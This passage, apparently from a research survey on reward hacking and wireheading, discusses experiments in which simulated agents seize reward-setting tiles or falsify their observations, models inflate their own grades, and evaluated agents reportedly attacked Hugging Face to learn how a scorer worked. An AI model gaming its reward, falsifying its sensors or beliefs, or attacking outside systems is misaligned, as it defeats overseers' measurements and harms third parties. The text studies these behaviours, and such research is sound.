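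Experiments have not settled whether current models pursue reward or act on habits that training reinforced. Africa and Ting found that models inflated their own grades when the grade was their reward. A model that pursued reward would do this, but so would a model with a reinforced habit of giving high grades. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to change how the grader works, tell the model, and see whether its behaviour shifts before any new rewards arrive. An agent that pursues reward should adapt at once, while a habit should persist until training changes it.

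### Direct tests

There are few direct tests of Dewey's and Hibbard's designs. The closest is *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019), which tested the problem the designs address but not the solution. It used a simulator that approximates AIXI by sampling possible futures. The agent moves around a grid, looking for a dispenser that gives rewards. *AIXIjs* (2017), which introduced the simulator, had already added a tile that lets the agent set its reward to about 10¹⁶, far more than it could get from the dispenser.

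Majha and colleagues built three further versions of this tile:

| What the tile changes | Effect |
|---|---|
| The reward function | Every state counts as worth the maximum |
| The observation signal | The agent always sees itself surrounded by rewards |
| The observation function | Every location looks as if it contains a reward |

The agents didn't always find the opportunity, but they consistently used it when they planned far enough ahead. The last two versions support Hibbard's diagnosis, because an agent whose reward depends on its observations has a reason to falsify them. The experiments are small, and in the original version a reward as large as 10¹⁶ makes the incentive about as strong as possible.

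The paper also analyses Hibbard's remedy, but reports no experiment on it. A cleaning robot whose reward depends on its beliefs gains nothing by closing its eyes. But if it can edit its own memory, it could insert the belief that the room is clean, or replace the program that updates its beliefs. Majha and colleagues leave open whether a robot that updates its beliefs perfectly would have any incentive to do either.

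Whether an agent gains by editing its beliefs depends on which beliefs are used to evaluate the future. The paper's equations compute each reward from the belief the agent holds at that time, so the agent can earn a high reward by editing its belief. The edit would earn it nothing under Hibbard's 2015 formula, which uses the agent's present model. An experiment could compare the two formulas by giving agents that use each formula a tile that rewrites their beliefs.

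Holtman's simulated car factory comes closer to testing Dewey's claim, since his agent evaluated futures by its current reward function and did not replace it with one that would change its behaviour. But the agent had a perfect model of its world and learned nothing, so the simulation left out the difficult steps in Hibbard's design, learning a model and connecting a goal to it. Hibbard's own example with three hidden variables would be a good place to add them. It has only eight possible states, so a program could learn the rules from the sensor readings, find the variable that matches the description, and then choose whether to use the switch that falsifies its sensors.
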